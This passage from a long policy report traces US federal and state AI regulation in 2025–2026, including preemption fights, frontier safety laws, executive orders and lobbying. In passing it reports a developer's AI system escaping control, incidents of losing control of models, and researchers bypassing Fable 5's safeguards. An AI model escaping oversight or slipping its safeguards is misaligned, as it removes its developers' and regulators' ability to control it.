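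Two Republican senators, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, then agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on matters such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, so the margin exaggerates the opposition and is weak evidence of how many senators would have accepted a milder version. The vote does show that the idea could not pass even with Republicans in control of both houses.

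House leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported them. They gave up in early December because too many members of both parties objected.

A few days later, on 11 December, Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It gave his officials several jobs:

- The attorney general would form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
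- The Commerce Department would review state laws within 90 days and identify the onerous ones.
- States with onerous laws would lose access to part of a $42 billion broadband programme, and other agencies would look for grants that they could restrict in the same way.
- The FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
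- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress to preempt state rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI.

None of this repeals a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The government can argue that a state is burdening trade with other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Free speech arguments may do better. Congress also controls federal spending, so agencies can attach only the conditions it has allowed to federal funds.

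The order can still have an effect without a court victory. A state that expects to lose broadband money, or to spend years in litigation, may weaken its law. Governors and legislators who are undecided about a bill also have a new reason to wait.

### From a moratorium to a federal standard

The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. CSIS describes a lean document with seven pillars, calling for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws. The administration said states should not regulate AI development, much as Andreessen Horowitz had asked. It also said it thought training on copyrighted works was legal but that the courts should decide.

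On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a stricter proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the maximum fine would be $1 million a day.

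The draft also required independent audits every six months, starting within a year of enactment. The auditors would need a federal licence and would see unredacted documents. They would judge both whether a company had followed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. The chemical industry's certifiers mostly checked procedures, a weakness that judging adequacy is meant to address. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws, shows that the required reports on new models would cover release dates, languages, intended uses and other items like those on Andreessen Horowitz's fact sheet. The reports would also cover risk assessments, outside testing and safeguards, which the firm had left out.

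In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this boundary is hard to draw, because a state that regulates chatbots may require changes to how a developer trains or tests the underlying model. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and would move the state laws on frontier safety to the federal level. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal rules.

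Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the AI safeguards group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The legal institute LawAI called the draft the best federal design so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry supported preemption, while the Texas Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter".

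The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text. They introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape of a leading developer's AI system that same week. The bill keeps the safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive the reports.

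The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

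| Attempt | How long | State laws it would block | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | 10 years | Almost any law that restricts AI | Replaced by the Senate compromise |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | The same, with exceptions such as child safety | Collapsed; the Senate removed the moratorium 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws specifically on model development | Revised |
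| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Before Congress |

The scope of preemption has shrunk with nearly every attempt, but its duration has not. An online analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, identifies a flaw in the FRONTIER Act that could make the duration important. The bill does not make preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states would still be unable to enforce their own, and nobody would have to publish anything. Companies already have the legal argument they would need to challenge the rules. In its roadmap, a16z warned that compulsory disclosure may be unconstitutional if it is unduly burdensome or goes beyond facts. One added sentence could end preemption if the federal duties were struck down.

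OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, but Congress has not passed it. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Since the midterms, Amodei has called for a stricter law and Londono for a lighter one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

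### How the state safety laws became lighter

California's SB 1047 was the strictest frontier AI bill any state legislature has passed. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to test their models, be able to shut them down, write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

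Industry won changes before the final vote. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies for causing harm rather than for choosing the wrong precautions. In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned new regulator, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it.

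His veto gave them what they wanted, but his reasons differed somewhat from theirs. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Taken literally, his objections were reasons to write a broader law.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored California's SB 1047, followed it with a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls it an attempt to turn years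 of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could admit to doing "essentially nothing" about a risk and still comply. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. This is a serious gap, but a company can be fined for breaking its current framework, so it has to weaken a promise publicly before it can stop keeping it.

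According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluations. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a federal testing agreement or Europe's voluntary code for AI developers. The final law granted a small part of that request by letting companies meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal standard if the state approves one.

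New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed even more. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. Its sponsor was Alex Bores, a state assembly member whose run for Congress the industry's super PACs later opposed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and made most of the text similar to California's, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

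| Law or bill | Main threshold | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Model costing over $100 million | Every year | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for a repeat |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Revenue over $500 million | Optional | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million |
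| RAISE Act, New York, as signed | Revenue over $500 million | Optional | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Revenue over $500 million | Every year | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Revenue over $500 million | Every six months | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million a day |

The fines show how much lighter the laws became. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model, a first serious violation of SB 1047 could have cost it $100 million. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework and 0.005% of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion. A fine that small would not change anyone's mind in the race between companies A and B, so the law has to work mainly through publicity.

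SB 1047's shutdown requirement has also disappeared. CSIS found it in none of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and concluded that the most burdensome proposals had failed while laws resembling the industry's existing practice had passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the move from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Some free-market analysts are content with the result. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

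Some states have moved toward more regulation. Illinois restored the annual audit in 2026. On 18 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which will probably include outside evaluators and reports on incidents where developers lose control of a model. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes that order and a wide-ranging new Connecticut law that covers frontier models.

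### Colorado and the court cases

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, instead regulated AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a place at school or medical treatment. It had no threshold for computing power or training cost, so it applied to ordinary employers as well as AI developers, though it exempted some businesses with fewer than 50 workers from part of the paperwork. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, document how the systems worked and assess their effects. The state could treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice, punishable by a fine of up to $20,000.

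Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and other businesses wanted a delay, narrower definitions and less liability. The legislature first postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. Under the new law, developers must tell their customers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it is unreliable, and people must be told when AI has materially influenced an important decision about them.

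Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to overturn Colorado's original 2024 law. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit, and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on rules for the replacement on 26 October. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though the suit leaves some doubt about that date. No court has struck down Colorado's approach, but the 2024 law never operated.

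A federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination after the state had repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 bans AI tools that turn pictures of clothed people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued five days before it took effect, arguing that the ban restricts free speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech argument, and the company appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI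 LLC v. Ellison*).

This case is hard to reconcile with the principle that states should police harmful uses of AI and leave its development to Congress. A ban on tools for making nude images of real people is about as close to regulating a harmful use as a state law could get. xAI can reply that the ban applies to the company that supplies the tool, whatever the customer intended, and that it covers some lawful images. The dispute suggests that distinguishing use from development will not settle who may regulate what.

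### Requests and results

| Request | Who made it | Result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal Biden's AI order | Many opponents of AI regulation | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Granted |
| Federal law in place of state AI laws | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Google | Congress rejected the moratorium and left preemption out of the defence bill; Trump issued an order | Not granted; FRONTIER Act pending |
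| No burdensome duties on model development | Andreessen Horowitz | No federal statute; transparency laws in California and New York, and audits in Illinois | Mostly granted federally, refused by several states |
| Voluntary federal testing | OpenAI | Agreements between CAISI and five developers; voluntary order in June 2026 | Granted, but without protection from state laws |
| No liability for customers' misuse | Google | No federal protection | Not granted |
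| Confirmation that training is fair use | All four companies | White House left it to the courts | Unresolved |
| Support for open models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Action Plan encouraged them | Granted as policy, not as law |
| Public computing power for startups | Andreessen Horowitz | Action Plan backed an existing research scheme | Partly granted |
| Veto of SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Newsom vetoed it | Granted, but SB 53 followed |
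| A weaker Colorado law | Technology companies and other businesses | Legislators delayed it, then replaced it | Largely granted; new law due in January |

The companies did best where a president or governor could act alone, and worst where they needed Congress to pass a law. This is partly because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Opponents of federal safety rules get what they want whenever Congress does nothing, but inaction also leaves the state laws in place.

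The federal government also took a step that none of the executives had requested when it used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. The administration had refused to require licences, but its use of export controls also kept models off the market.

### Why a match does not prove influence

A government may do what a company wants for its own reasons. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so he would very likely have repealed it even if no executive had written to him. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that lobbying was effective. Suppose the repeal had a 95% chance of happening with effective lobbying and a 90% chance without it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that lobbying was effective should, after seeing the repeal, raise that estimate only to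 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

A policy change is stronger evidence of effective lobbying if it was unlikely to happen otherwise. Suppose legislators had a 60% chance of dropping the audits from SB 53 with effective lobbying and a 20% chance without it. If we initially put the probability of effective lobbying at 50%, seeing the audits dropped would raise it to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. These probabilities are invented, and choosing realistic ones requires evidence about the decision itself. By the same reasoning, a long list of granted requests can be very weak evidence of influence if the government was going to grant most of them anyway.

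A law or bill can also resemble a company's position even though the company took that position later. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap includes similar items. But the roadmap quotes a veto that Newsom issued two weeks after he signed SB 53, so it cannot have caused that part of the law. The firm may have been accepting a duty that it could no longer avoid. Similarly, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act two months after sponsors introduced the bill. Without those dates, a reader might conclude that Congress was following the company.

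A company may have influence even when lawmakers refuse its request. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, but the proposal might never have reached the Senate without industry's support. A law that a company opposed may still be much weaker than it would have been without that opposition.

Successive drafts of a bill are better evidence, because they show which words changed and when. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to drop its ban on dangerous releases. CSIS reports that an audit requirement in an earlier version met "fierce opposition" before it was removed. This makes industry influence on the RAISE Act quite likely. Establishing it would require knowing what the companies told Hochul's office and whether she would have asked for the same changes without them.

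## Executives' access to the White House

In May 2026, Trump called off an order on testing frontier models, then signed a weaker version twelve days later. Reporters have reconstructed much of what executives told the government about the order. Officials and industry figures, most of them anonymous, described the calls and meetings behind both decisions.

### Sacks's post

Sacks, who co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee. That status is for people the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year, and it let Sacks keep his job at Craft. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked whether he had exceeded the limit.

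Federal law makes it a crime for officials, including part-time ones, to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. The White House can waive the ban if it judges the interest too small to affect the official's integrity. It gave Sacks one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI, after he agreed to sell many of his holdings in both.

The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, including those held through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict of interest false and said that the post had cost him money. The count is weak evidence of how much he stood to gain, because it omits the investments' values, and a startup that merely uses AI might not benefit from weaker testing of frontier models. The waivers made his work lawful, but he still had a financial interest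 in AI policy.

That same month, someone leaked a draft of Trump's December order against state AI laws. The draft would have required the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulatory commissions to consult Sacks as they carried out the order. Nguyen called this a power play to become the gatekeeper of American AI policy in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, and reported in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that it also made him enemies among Trump's supporters. The signed order still made Sacks one of two advisers responsible for drafting a federal law to override state AI laws.

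Sacks left the post in late March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He no longer ran AI policy but could still reach the president by phone.

### The cancelled signing

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave it only to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos's hacking abilities, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

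The government was soon deciding who could use Anthropic's model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving it to more companies. Officials paid less attention to who received OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

Officials spent weeks negotiating a more formal system. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a process like the one for approving new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. Under the much milder draft that emerged, developers could ask whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and could then give the government access up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, called the draft about as modest an intervention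 as the federal government could put on paper. Frazier had a stake in the idea, since he and Dean Ball had proposed a similar period of early access.

Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the scheme. Early in the week of 18 May, Sacks told officials who briefed him that he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the *Washington Post*'s account. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90.

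On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks began to object. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his staff, and the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Some of the guests were already on planes. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

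Sacks had made several arguments to the president, and officials had an answer to most of them:

- He said that reviews would delay even small updates to existing models. Officials replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait.
- He warned that reviews could cost America the race with China. Some officials thought China could use unreviewed models to attack the United States.
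- He feared that a future president would abuse the system. Officials pointed out that a future president would not be bound by the order anyway.

The last reply is legally correct but does not quite answer Sacks, because a future president who wanted compulsory reviews would find the tests and staff already in place. According to Pigman, Sacks had said on his podcast that "doomers" wanted to use Mythos to build permanent infrastructure in Washington. He also argued that government approvals were unnecessary because Anthropic and its rivals were already keeping such models from the public. That argument stopped holding a few weeks later, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards.

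### The order Trump signed

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a decision forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the text that night and signed it on Tuesday without a ceremony.

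The order, EO 14409, sets up a voluntary process that gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Under the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Developers and officials then choose "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities, to get the model early so they can repair their systems.

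The 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, although most news reports described it as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long only those partners may have the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the government and a developer could keep a model within that group indefinitely. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model or provide new money for the work.

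The shorter window would still have reduced the number of models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a three-month period in which companies released six models. If each review had lasted the full 90 days, the government would have had about six models under review at any time. With 30-day reviews, it would have had about two.

### What the anonymous accounts can establish

Process tracing is a method for finding the cause of a single decision. A researcher lists the steps each possible explanation requires, then looks for evidence of them. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. For example, a call cannot have caused Trump to cancel the signing if it came after he cancelled. Other evidence can nearly prove an explanation, because it would be very unlikely if the explanation were false. A draft with Sacks's changes marked in Trump's handwriting would be such evidence, but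 nobody has published anything like it.

A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had called that morning and "derailed" the order. Other people confirmed that he had raised objections with Trump. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

It is less clear that Musk and Zuckerberg contributed to the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Silicon override* opens by crediting last-minute calls from industry leaders, but one of the people it cites placed Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had postponed the signing. Trump then told his staff that the order could not go forward. That sequence fits the denials from Musk and Meta. If it is right, the two men did not cause the postponement, though they may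 have helped to shelve the order afterwards.

Anonymous accounts are more reliable about events that several people could see, such as a cancelled meeting, than about why the president changed his mind, because very few people heard the calls. The officials who blamed Sacks had lost weeks of work, and it was easier to blame an outsider than to admit that they had misjudged the president. Several newspapers may also have relied on the same official, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

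| Explanation for the cancelled signing | Evidence for it | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks persuaded Trump | He called that morning, and staff had expected the signing to go ahead | Nobody has published a record of the call |
| Trump disliked the order anyway | One source said he "just hates regulation" | He signed a similar order 12 days later |
| Companies thought 90 days was too long | Industry officials had asked for 14 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the scheme |
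| Too few chief executives could attend | Four people said this was part of the reason | Trump complained about the text, and later signed without any guests |
| Agencies disagreed about who should be in charge | The Commerce Department and intelligence agencies both wanted the testing role | Trump did not mention it |

Several of these explanations may be partly true, but the most plausible is that Trump was already reluctant and Sacks gave him a reason to stop. The call might have achieved nothing if Trump had liked the order. Semafor reported that Sacks also had allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

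The call delayed the order by 12 days, and the revised version cut the review period by two-thirds. WIRED's sources said that little else of substance had changed. Sacks had asked for a shorter review before the cancellation, and he dropped his opposition once the window was 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But industry officials had also asked for a shorter review, so he might have won the change even if the ceremony had gone ahead.

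*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing and had secured a voluntary system when others wanted a compulsory one. The leaked May draft already proposed a voluntary system and contained the same clause, almost word for word, so neither resulted from the cancellation. Sacks may have won both points earlier or defended them in the final talks.

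### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Fable 5, a frontier model, off the market. Amazon had told the government that its researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Press accounts described a phone call by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. When a member of Congress asked about one such report, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler declined to confirm or deny it, according to S&P Global. If the reports are right, Jassy's access helped bring about government intervention a few weeks after another executive's access had helped hold it back.

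On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, a source told Fortune (2026). Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who used export-control powers to require government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

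Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, agreed that the response was out of proportion and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

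An administration official said Anthropic could have avoided the export controls by taking the government's request to fix the problem more seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official also claimed that nobody could reach Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the company's executives had been in touch within 15 minutes.

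The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may have motivated the export controls. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that the quarrel had influenced the export controls, and no public evidence settles the matter. The unequal treatment of GPT-5.5 is suspicious, but officials may simply have reacted to the warning they received.

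The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the bypass, and the company restored Fable worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

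### Is it licensing?

The administration's order does not allow its testing provisions to be read as authorising a compulsory licence, and the White House said on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models. After the action against Anthropic, an official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats.

The clause in the order prevents officials from using the testing section to require a licence, but it does not limit their other powers, and Lutnick used one of those. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), he extended rules on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model, which no government had done before. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left open whether the law allows this.

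*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues from the order of events that a company in OpenAI's position is not really free to refuse the government, even if nobody threatens it. Officials had asked Anthropic to hold back its models, but it released them anyway and lost them for 19 days. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI did what the government asked and waited for permission. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to one president holding such power in secret.

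These events support the claim that in the summer of 2026 a company could not safely release a model as capable as Mythos if the White House objected, which is de facto licensing for such a model. They do not show that every frontier model needs permission, because they involved only two developers over about a month, and both had models with unusual hacking abilities.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the practice has spread. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) stated that roughly 100 organisations had early access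 to models, although the government had published no criteria for choosing them. It also cited reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who usually oppose regulation. Dean Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify for a licence. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, had warned in early May that officials who control a model's release can demand other concessions, such as changes to its answers about federal policy. He pointed to China, where a duty to register algorithms gradually became a licensing system. Londono, of the Cato Institute, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but feared that the NSA's discretion would let the government punish companies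 it disliked. Writing ten days before Lutnick's letter, he gave Anthropic as an example of such a company.

Critics of the present arrangement complain that informal power can be worse than law. Congress could pass a statute that publishes the threshold for review, sets a deadline and lets companies appeal to a court. For now, developers have to guess what officials want and stay on good terms with them. Large companies can do that more easily than startups, and Just Security suggests that some of them may prefer the informal system. The libertarian concern about regulatory capture therefore applies to private phone calls with officials at least as much as to public rules.

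Informal power can be temporary, which is an advantage for its critics. Fable came back in 19 days, and the next president can quickly cancel the order, whereas a licensing agency might last for decades. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process the government would improvise under pressure, and the events of June fit that warning. But Sacks's intervention probably did not cause the improvisation. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so even if Trump had signed the order on 21 May, their deadline would have been 20 July, more than five weeks after Lutnick's letter.

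In September the White House returned to voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls after a roundtable with Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. One is what happens if the government still objects when the 30 days in the June order run out, which the order does not specify.

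## Lobbying money, elections and polls

Private phone calls to the president leave no public record, but American law requires companies to report their lobbying spending and super PACs to report their election spending. These filings are reliable records of the amounts spent, but they provide much less information about what the spending achieved.

### What the filings record

A company that lobbies the federal government reports every three months its total lobbying spending, its lobbyists' names, the issues and bills they worked on, and which houses of Congress or agencies they contacted. It does not have to report how much it spent on each issue, whom it met or which side of a bill it took. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive's call to the White House may never appear in these reports.

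Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on separate schedules for the money they receive, the money they pay out and their independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. An independent expenditure is money spent to support or attack a candidate, for example on an advertisement, without any campaign's help. A super PAC has to name its donors, but a nonprofit that donates to one usually does not have to name its own.

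Payments can also be hard to trace. The Intercept reported that the largest AI network, Leading the Future, had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Federal totals also leave out spending on state elections. Chenoweth reported in August, in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), that both sides of the AI dispute have been spending on those races.

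### What the companies spend on lobbying

Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) counted $41 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and trade groups in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. The first-quarter figures below come from a list reprinted by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), and the second-quarter figures from Issue One.

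| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta's total is the largest, but it is a poor measure of AI lobbying because the company also lobbies on taxes, privacy, online safety and many other issues. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, barely more than the $5.8 million that Axios reported for the same quarter a year earlier in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

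Lobbying spending has grown quickly at the specialist AI companies. In the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $910,000 and OpenAI's for-profit company reported spending $620,000, according to Axios (2025). By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending had more than doubled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled.

None of these totals measures opposition to regulation. Anthropic, for example, spends more than OpenAI and has asked for stricter rules. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that companies disagree about oversight. It also quotes the head of an AI safety group, who complains that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's lobbying budget is a clear counterexample.

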